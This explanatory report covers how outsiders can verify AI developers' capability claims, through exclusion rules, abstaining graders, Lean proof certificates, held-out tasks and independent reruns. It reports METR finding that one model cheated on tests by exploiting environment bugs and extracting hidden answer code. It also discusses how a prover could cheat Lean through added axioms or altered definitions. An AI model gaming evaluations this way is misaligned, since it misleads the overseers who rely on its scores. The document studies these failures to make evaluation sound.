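The upper bound for Grok 4 is unrealistic, since a model that solved one problem in 40 is very unlikely to have solved all of the next eight. But technical failures can be related to difficulty, because a server is more likely to time out when a model runs for a long time, and models run longest on hard problems.

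Epoch found a better solution for DeepSeek-V3.2. The service hosting the model failed so often that Epoch drew 100 problems at random and retried each until it finished. The smaller sample made the score less precise, but leaving out the other problems did not bias it because the sample was random.

When a run exploits the test, the model itself causes the uncertainty. NIST has pointed out that agents that can write and run code can complete a task in many ways its designers did not intend. The clearest example of the effect on a score comes from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment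 or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

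The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which made the interval so wide that it is practically worthless. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so losing even a few leaves almost no data on the longest tasks.

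METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. Its standard rule is reasonable, because a model that cheats has not demonstrated the ability the task is meant to test. But the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, because the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had been unable to cheat. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the estimate depends partly on how clearly the evaluator stated the rules.

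### Answers already in the literature

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved 10 open Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The problems were listed as open on a website run by Thomas Bloom, who used "open" to mean that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reports. The OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted their mistake, and most of the original posts disappeared.

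Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem and received a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to look for lost solutions to other Erdős problems and found nine, along with partial solutions to 11 more. The search was sensible, and all ten full solutions count if the claim is about searching the literature, but none count if it is about solving open problems. Regrading the proofs would not have revealed the difference, because the proofs were valid.

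AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In May 2026, Physics World reported that OpenAI had used AI to disprove Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture. It is still hard to establish that a result is new, and this creates a bias, because people look hardest for earlier proofs of the problems a model solved and hardly look for proofs of those it failed. To treat both alike, someone has to search the literature for every problem on the list, preferably before the test. Epoch AI did something close to this for its Erdős benchmark, since the problems Bloom picked for it were all still open in August 2026.

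### Graders that can decline to judge

If an automated grader reports a confidence score with each verdict, the developer can set a threshold and send any output with a lower score to human experts. The share of outputs left to the grader is its coverage, and the share of its verdicts on those outputs that are wrong is its selective risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold, which gives a risk-coverage curve. The smaller the area under the curve, the better the confidence scores separate the grader's correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

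These are four points on such a curve for an invented grader and 1,000 outputs.

| Outputs judged | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12% |
| 850 | 85% | 51 | 6% |
| 600 | 60% | 12 | 2% |
| 400 | 40% | 4 | 1% |

A developer could truthfully say that this grader is wrong only 2% of the time, provided it added that this holds for 60% of the outputs. The grader makes 69 of its 120 mistakes on the 150 outputs where it is least confident, so its accuracy on those is little better than chance. Dropping them improves the grader's error rate but does not show whether the model solved those tasks.

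Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, turn the curve into a procedure for factual questions. They first run the grader on cases with known answers. For each threshold, they count the wrong verdicts and calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate. They then choose the threshold with the most coverage that keeps this limit below a target. When the grader's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, then abstains if its confidence is still too low. With a target of 20%, one of their graders could judge about 45% of the answers on a trivia benchmark without searching.

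The guarantee assumes that the known cases resemble the new ones, which is doubtful if the new ones come from a stronger model or harder problems. Trying many thresholds on the same data and keeping the best one also weakens the guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues report a more cautious version that corrects for the search. The error target also counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together. If only 50 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a grader could reject all 50, accept 150 wrong ones, and still meet a 20% target, even though every output it accepted was wrong. For a claim about solved problems, the developer would need to set a separate target for accepted outputs.

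### Rules for leaving cases out

Medical researchers met the same problem in clinical trials, where patients stop taking a drug or disappear before the trial ends. Suppose 100 patients receive a drug and 20 stop because of side effects. Of the 80 who finish, 48 (60%) recover. Of the 20 who stop, only 4 recover, so the rate for all 100 is 52%. If 52% of patients on a placebo also recover, the drug has not improved recovery, but a researcher who counted only those who finished would report an eight-percentage-point benefit.

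The intention-to-treat rule prevents this by counting every patient in the group to which chance assigned them, whatever happened afterward. The equivalent for an AI test is to count every task the evaluator gave the model. Researchers still need assumptions or bounds for the missing outcomes of patients who lose contact with the trial. Trials also commonly allow researchers to exclude a patient later if the patient was never eligible, as long as the person who decides does not know the patient's outcome. A defective task is much like an ineligible patient.

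The developer should write down its exclusion rules before anyone sees the results. A wrong answer is a natural reason to recheck a task, so even an honest reviewer may check mostly failures, which can inflate the score. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and one task in ten is defective regardless of whether the model passed it. Removing all ten defective tasks leaves about 54 passes out of 90, so the score stays at 60%. A reviewer who looks for defects only among the failures will find about four, and removing them raises the score to 62.5%. If the reviewer is also lenient and finds reasons to discard ten failures, the score rises to 66.7%.

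For the same reason, whoever decides on an exclusion should not know whether the model passed the task. This is difficult because people often discover a defect only when a strong model disagrees with the answer key. According to Epoch AI, several models had correctly answered one public FrontierMath problem as written, but its author had meant to ask a different question. One way to handle this is to let anyone who has seen the results nominate suspicious tasks, then mix them with tasks that nobody has nominated and give the whole set to a reviewer who sees only the questions, answer keys and tests. The developer can explain technical faults to the reviewer but should not make the decision, because it benefits whenever a task its model failed is excluded.

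The evaluator then publishes a list of the exclusions with a reason for each. If the tasks are secret, the list can omit their content. Epoch's changelog is a good model in some respects. It dates and describes each change, lists the models that gained from the January corrections, and assigns a new version number so readers can tell which scores are comparable.

Finally, the evaluator should report results with and without the exclusions. Suppose a reviewer sorts the 15 uncertain cases as follows.

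| Cause | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defective task that nobody can repair | 4 | Leave out |
| Interrupted run | 3 | After a rerun, 2 pass and 1 fails |
| Run that exploited the test | 2 | Both fail |
| Answer already published, in a test of new results | 1 | Fails |
| Experts still divided | 5 | Unresolved |

The model now has 62 passes, 29 failures and 5 unresolved cases on 96 tasks, so its success rate is between 64.6% and 69.8%. If the four defective tasks are counted as unresolved instead of excluded, the range is 62% to 71%. Both ranges are narrower than the original 60% to 75%, and a reader who disagrees with one of the decisions can recalculate the range.

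### What strict rules can hide

The simplest strict rule is to count every uncertain case as a failure. This gives the developer a reason to resolve such cases, which it is better placed to do than anyone else because it controls the outputs, the logs and often the tasks. The rule also leaves less room for argument about individual cases.

Strict scoring can greatly understate what a model can do. Under PHYBench's original verdicts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 26.5% instead of 90.2%. A strict count of OpenAI's October results would accept only the third or so with machine-checked proofs, although even the critic Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Always counting uncertain cases as failures also gives developers less reason to test models on research problems that only a few specialists can judge.

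Which bound to use depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone deciding whether to buy a product or believe an announcement can reasonably start from the lower bound and leave the developer to supply evidence for a higher figure. Someone asking whether a model is dangerous has to take the upper bound seriously, because a capability that the test failed to confirm may still exist. METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because its upper estimate of more than 270 hours was far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. It turned to benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

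## Proofs and other evidence that anyone can check by machine

Some outputs come with evidence that a simple program can check, so outsiders don't have to trust the developer's grader. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, meaning data that lets anyone confirm an answer mechanically, regardless of who produced it or how.

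Certificates are most valuable when correct outputs are rare, because even a fairly accurate grader may then accept as many wrong outputs as correct ones. A sound proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, so even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the proofs it accepts are reliable and nobody has to regrade a sample of them.

### How Lean checks a proof

The most general certificate in mathematics is a proof in a language such as Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and mathematicians soon began using it. In Lean, a statement is a type, a precise description of a kind of data, and a proof is a program that produces data of that type. Checking the proof means checking that the program has the right type.

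The process starts with a formal statement. This one says that the sum of two odd integers is even:

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

`Odd` and `Even` are definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof. To complete the theorem, the prover replaces it with an argument:

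```lean
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines express *a* as 2*m* + 1 and *b* as 2*n* + 1. The third gives *m* + *n* + 1 as half of the sum and calls `omega`, an automatic routine, to do the arithmetic.

A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks every step. `omega` has to supply a complete proof of the arithmetic for the kernel to check, and the kernel checks a proof by an AI model in the same way. Lean has had bugs before, and the kernel could contain one. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

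The kernel accepts axioms (basic assumptions) without proof, so a prover could cheat by adding the theorem itself as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and the list also shows any remaining `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice, so any other entry needs an explanation.

A prover could also change what the statement means. Someone who redefined `Even` to cover every integer could prove a theorem that looked exactly like the one above but was worthless. To prevent this, the statement and its definitions are kept in a separate challenge file that the prover cannot edit. A comparison program checks that the finished proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only the permitted axioms. An auditor then has to read only the challenge file and the definitions behind it, which may be a few pages, instead of the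 proof, which may run to millions of lines.

Someone still has to judge whether the challenge file matches the claim as stated in ordinary language, and a mismatch can be hard to spot. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a text that defines a number as the smallest one with some property. If no number has the property, the definition is meaningless, but Lean's function for finding the smallest such number returns 0. A theorem about this nonexistent number can therefore compile without warning.

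Such errors can affect whole projects. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Members of the Lean community soon objected, and one examined a book in which Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements and found no accurate formalizations.

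### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 as both a written proof and a Lean proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes the paper as a dense, 166-page manuscript. On October 6, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the two proofs do not match, although a developer that publishes both may give the impression that the Lean proof confirms the written one.

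The researchers first demonstrated the problem on a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), even though the written argument was wrong.

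In the Navier–Stokes paper, the first mismatch concerns a lemma about reversing a certain derivative of a function *F* of two periodic variables. To control *m* derivatives of the result, the paper needs to control *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, and the Lean proof needs *m* + 5. The paper breaks *F* into waves with frequencies *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency *k* has size at most about (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m* + 4). Reversing the derivative can multiply this by about 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by |*k*|^*m*. That leaves (1 + |*k*|)^−3, whose sum over all two-dimensional frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4, so it needs one more derivative. Its estimate is weaker than the paper's but evidently strong enough, because the Lean proof still reaches the final theorem.

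The second mismatch is larger. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of a difference between two velocities. The Lean proof's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the two bounds are hard to compare. The Lean proof also uses different inequalities and does not use a result that the paper takes from the literature.

Bastounis and colleagues trace such differences to the way AI models produce Lean proofs. The model revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, but Lean does not check how closely the attempt follows the original. If the original contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

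OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, Hindustan Times reports. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the company confirmed the discrepancy, which the researchers had noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem. The mismatch is therefore no reason to doubt the theorem, but it matters for the capability claim. A group of agents wrote the original proof, and a different model translated it into Lean. If the translating model replaced parts of the argument, it may have repaired gaps, so the Lean proof does not show that the agents had a complete proof. Mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper also have to check it themselves, unless the Lean code proves the same lemma.

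The study also argues that no program can decide, for every possible text, whether a faithful translation exists. This limit matters less for an auditor, who has to compare only one paper with one Lean proof. If the paper is long, that comparison is still slow work for experts.

Even when a formal statement is accurate, the result may be less interesting than the headline suggests. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) explains that OpenAI's proof applies a contrived external force to the fluid. The official problem allows this, but most experts had been working on fluids without one. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the prize problem settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

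### The Riemann hypothesis

The best example so far of outsiders checking an AI result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no conventional paper, so there was no written proof that the Lean version could contradict.

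The formal statement was also in place long before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added the mathematics behind the hypothesis to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. Alpöge proved that statement, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the argument.

The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof on November 21. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people had rebuilt it by then. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who had criticized OpenAI's single-agent claims as unverified, ran his own checks and published a log. The table combines the checks that unwire.hk describes with details from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

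| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's definition | Two independent tools found the same statement |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Rebuild the proof on an isolated machine | An identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes |
| Run the checker nanoda, written in the language Rust | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
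| Run the checker con-leche | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| Run the checker lean4lean | Accepted every file, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the communities' joint statement, which describes two further precautions. First, Lean source files can run other code when they compile, so the checkers worked on an inert export that contained only the proof. Second, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which guards against a model exploiting a bug in the checker. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to catch a faulty definition.

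None of these people needed to have access to Claude or understand the argument. Few could have understood it, since Alpöge himself acknowledged that the proof uses methods outside his expertise. According to ENTER.CO, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought that the formal proof was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing did not indicate doubt about the proof.

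### Yang–Mills theory

By contrast, when OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on October 26, it gave the proof only to a committee of physicists. The announcement, which Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the written proof to September 9 and the completed Lean version to October 16. OpenAI could therefore have published a certificate with the claim. AGMAI, the group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releases, called for immediate publication.

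Outsiders had nothing to check for two weeks, until the committee declared itself satisfied on November 10 and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that committee members had checked that the formalization corresponded to the problem. They continued to withhold the written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand". Woit recounts in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that they released it later in November, after what they called "a good deal of controversy". Anyone can now examine both the code and the written proof. The committee has also published assessments of OpenAI's related claims about other physical theories, but Woit describes these as highly incomplete.

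The remaining dispute is about what the theorem means. The official prize problem has two parts, and OpenAI claims to have solved only the first, the existence of the theory. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that it has not solved even that part. He points out that the official description accepts a weak form of existence only if the solver also proves further properties, and he says OpenAI proved only the weak form. The committee judged that the proof solves the first part. Committee member Arthur Jaffe wrote the official description with Edward Witten, who called the result a "very important milestone".

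A proof checker cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that the Lean proof is valid. But publishing the code made a precise objection possible. In October, Woit could only guess what OpenAI meant by "existence". Within hours of the release in November, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof.

### Programs that check solutions to open problems

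A machine can also check certificates that are not formal proofs. Epoch AI chose the unsolved problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems so that a purpose-built program, called a verifier, can check proposed solutions. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with integer coefficients whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as the group M23. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists, but nobody has found one. A computer can quickly test any candidate a model proposes.

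Other problems ask for a construction that works for every positive integer, and no program can test infinitely many cases. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announces a 14-problem pilot in which the model answers such problems by submitting an algorithm. The verifier runs the algorithm on large integers for which no construction is known. Success is strong evidence of a general solution but not a proof. Epoch accepts this weaker standard because it allows many more problems into the benchmark.

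The verifiers may contain mistakes, so Epoch reviews their code and tests them on variants of the problems with known solutions. A mathematician also has to confirm each accepted answer before it counts, because a verifier may accept something that meets the written conditions without being the advance the problem's author had in mind. A solution could also rest on an overlooked earlier paper, on ideas from a human collaborator, or on a month of brute-force search by a supercomputer. Epoch listed these caveats in advance so that nobody could accuse it of changing its criteria later.

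Epoch said it did not use Lean because some problems are hard to formalize, a Lean requirement would test formalization as well as mathematics, and AI systems might exploit obscure bugs in Lean. The checks on the Riemann proof suggest that the concern about bugs has become less serious.

Relying on verifiers limits the benchmark to problems that ask for concrete objects or algorithms. A program can confirm that an object has some property, but it usually cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so a model's failure on any one problem is hard to interpret.

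### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate does not show how much of the work the model did alone. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks and set the direction of the research, although he said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The Lean files would be the same if Claude had worked alone or if Alpöge had supplied every important idea. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that the verification does not show that the public version of Claude would produce such a proof from a single question. The files also do not prove that a particular model was involved, which would take other evidence, such as cryptographic proofs that the model was run.

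Readers also can't tell from a proof how much compute was used to find it. The same proof could have taken a thousand dollars of computing or a hundred million. OpenAI's estimate of the compute behind its October results is therefore just as hard to check for the results with Lean proofs as for those without.

Failed attempts leave no certificate. Epoch sells access to its verifiers, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. Buyers must report any success to Epoch and the problem's author. Epoch mentions no duty to report failures, so a developer could run thousands of unsuccessful attempts without outsiders knowing.

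A proof checker also cannot establish whether a result is new. GPT-5 found already published solutions to Erdős problems, and Lean would have accepted them too if someone had formalized them.

Most capabilities that developers advertise have no certificate of this kind. A program can come with a proof that it meets a formal specification, but developers usually rely on tests instead. Nobody has a formal statement of what a correct answer would be for legal advice, medical diagnosis, business analysis or a research plan. Scientific claims also depend on observation. OpenAI described part of its physics release as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Woit objects that the construction lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. Lean can confirm that a mathematical object exists, but physicists have to test by experiment whether it describes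 nature.

Claims that a model cannot do something are even harder to verify, because no finite set of failed attempts proves that it can't. A developer may report that its model failed every test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but the model might succeed with a different prompt or a larger budget.

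## Rerunning the test: model access, held-out tasks and sealed evaluation

When an output comes without a certificate, the most complete check is to rerun the test. In a full replication, an outsider runs the same system on tasks the developer has never seen and grades the outputs with its own grader. A rerun can expose a developer that used a different model from the one it announced or gave the model more help than it reported. Regrading the developer's outputs can expose a lenient grader, but not these problems.

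Evaluators can check the published number by rerunning the test on the developer's original tasks. They can also use new tasks of similar difficulty to check whether the model has a general ability or does well only on tasks it has seen before.

### Conditions that have to match

For the two scores to be comparable, the outsider needs the same model version, tools, memory, prompts, sampling settings, number of attempts, compute limit and edition of the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the software around a model, called a scaffold or harness, greatly affects agents' test scores, especially with weaker models. The biggest source of errors is faults in the services through which testers access a model, and new models are affected most. A developer that runs its model on its own servers probably avoids many of these faults, so an outsider can get a lower score even if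 both parties are careful and honest.

The best-known gap between a developer's result and an independent one concerns OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 could answer more than 25% of the questions in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch published its own result of about 10% on April 18, 2025, just after the model's public release.

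Several conditions had changed between the two tests. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's suggestions that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing per question or a different subset of problems. Epoch had also used a newer edition of FrontierMath, and the model OpenAI released used less computing than the one it had tested in December. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, notes that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, mentioned "aggressive" computing settings when he announced the 25%. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Both scores may therefore have been accurate, but the headline score came from a system that customers could not buy.

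In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a larger gap, having measured both scores itself. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's results with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

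| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The adapter's runs were cheaper at every setting, so a bigger budget does not explain its higher scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. The 99.9% score fairly describes what a customer could build with the model, but it is a poor basis for comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose widely quoted 7.8% came from the standard harness. The model scored 62.7% on that harness.

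OpenAI itself had drawn attention to the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The resulting score was 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In the same article, François Chollet of ARC Prize accepts that companies may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

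Chance produces smaller differences. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in a run through the ChatGPT website and six in a run with Epoch's usual software. Only four of the solved problems were the same, so comparing the totals alone would have missed the difference.

Developers can also change a published number. According to The Next Web, Fortune found that OpenAI altered five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publication. The FrontierMath score for a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. That is plausible, but an outsider needs to know which version of the claim to check and what the developer changed between versions.

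Developers seldom disclose enough for an exact rerun. In *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 audit, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only the information released with each claim. Chaudhury rated 21% of the claims, or about 13, as directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure and lack of access to the materials needed to repeat it. The sample is small, and the claims that weren't directly verifiable may well be true.

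Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit that used a different standard, had somewhat more favorable results. It rated 412 claims in model descriptions and evaluation reports and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the lowest well-supported share, at 26.3%.

### Where independent scores agree

Independent reruns often confirm developers' claims. Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, for the best model from each of eight companies.

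| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch compared eight reported scores with its own results. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. The other seven reported scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, which could easily be chance. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

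This comparison is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but it could not have detected modest exaggeration. Epoch's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer could add four or five points to its score and usually go undetected. GPQA Diamond also leaves little room for disagreement, since grading a multiple-choice answer takes no judgment and the model needs no elaborate software. Confirming a score on one test is also little evidence about scores on another. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score held up reasonably well, although Meta had entered a specially tuned version of the model on the LM Arena leaderboard.

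### The FrontierMath problems OpenAI does not have

Even if a rerun of a public test matches the developer's score, the model may still have seen the questions in training. Held-out tasks can rule this out, and FrontierMath allows a direct comparison between problems OpenAI has and problems it doesn't.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

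Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports which problems and solutions OpenAI had. On Tiers 1–3, the easier part, OpenAI had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237 of them, but not to the other 53. On Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions. Only the other 20 were fully held out, with OpenAI having neither the problems nor the solutions. The table adds the results for an earlier model from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The table's problem counts for GPT-5.4 Pro are calculated from Epoch's percentages.

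| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) |

If OpenAI's access had inflated the scores, the middle column would be higher. It is ten points higher on Tiers 1–3 but much lower for both models on Tier 4. Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 result and considers neither GPT-5.4 Pro difference statistically significant.

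These results are largely inconclusive because there are so few problems. A 95% confidence interval for the difference on Tiers 1–3 runs from about 4 percentage points in favor of the problems without solutions to 25 points in favor of the others. On Tier 4, each held-out problem changes the success rate by five points. If access had raised a model's success rate from 30% to 50%, a comparison of 28 problems with 20 would miss that difference at least two times in three. Measuring such a gap to within five points would take about 770 problems in each group.

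The two groups may also differ in difficulty. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a Tier 4 gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur about 3% of the time if the groups were equally hard for the model. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the figure is about 7%. The held-out problems were probably easier for these models, which could hide a benefit from access. If models from other companies, whose developers had neither group, show the same gap, difficulty explains it. All these results predate Epoch's correction of 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026.

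The comparison matters less now that scores have risen so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the tier's 41 private problems. Epoch AI still gives OpenAI only a subset of these problems, so the model missed at most one of those OpenAI does not have. Access to solutions is therefore unlikely to explain the score.

Held-out questions do not stay completely hidden, because they pass through OpenAI's servers whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model through the company's website or API. There is no sign that OpenAI has misused them, but a cautious evaluator would replace them from time to time.

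### Fixing the test in advance with fingerprints

Outsiders can test an unreleased model without receiving a copy of it, usually through temporary access to an interface. Epoch AI had this kind of access when it ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on unsolved Erdős problems. ARC Prize recognizes a score as verified only if its own staff have tested the model on a hidden set of tasks, and it publishes its testing policy. But an outsider using an interface has to trust that the developer's server is running the right model.

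One safeguard is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Publishing the hash therefore commits the owner to the file's contents without revealing them. If the contents are short or easy to guess, such as a verdict of "accept" or "reject", the owner first adds a long random string, because otherwise anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

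A developer and an outside evaluator could use fingerprints as follows.

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and of the settings for the test.
2. The evaluator writes the tasks and publishes a fingerprint of the tasks, the reference answers, and the rules for grading and exclusions.
3. The developer receives the tasks without the answers, runs the model, and publishes a fingerprint of the complete list of outputs.
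4. The evaluator grades the outputs, and both sides open the files to whoever is to check the result.

A developer that fixed the weights before anyone wrote the tasks cannot have trained the model on them. The order of the steps also prevents the evaluator from changing the answer key after seeing the outputs, and the developer from improving an output after seeing the key.

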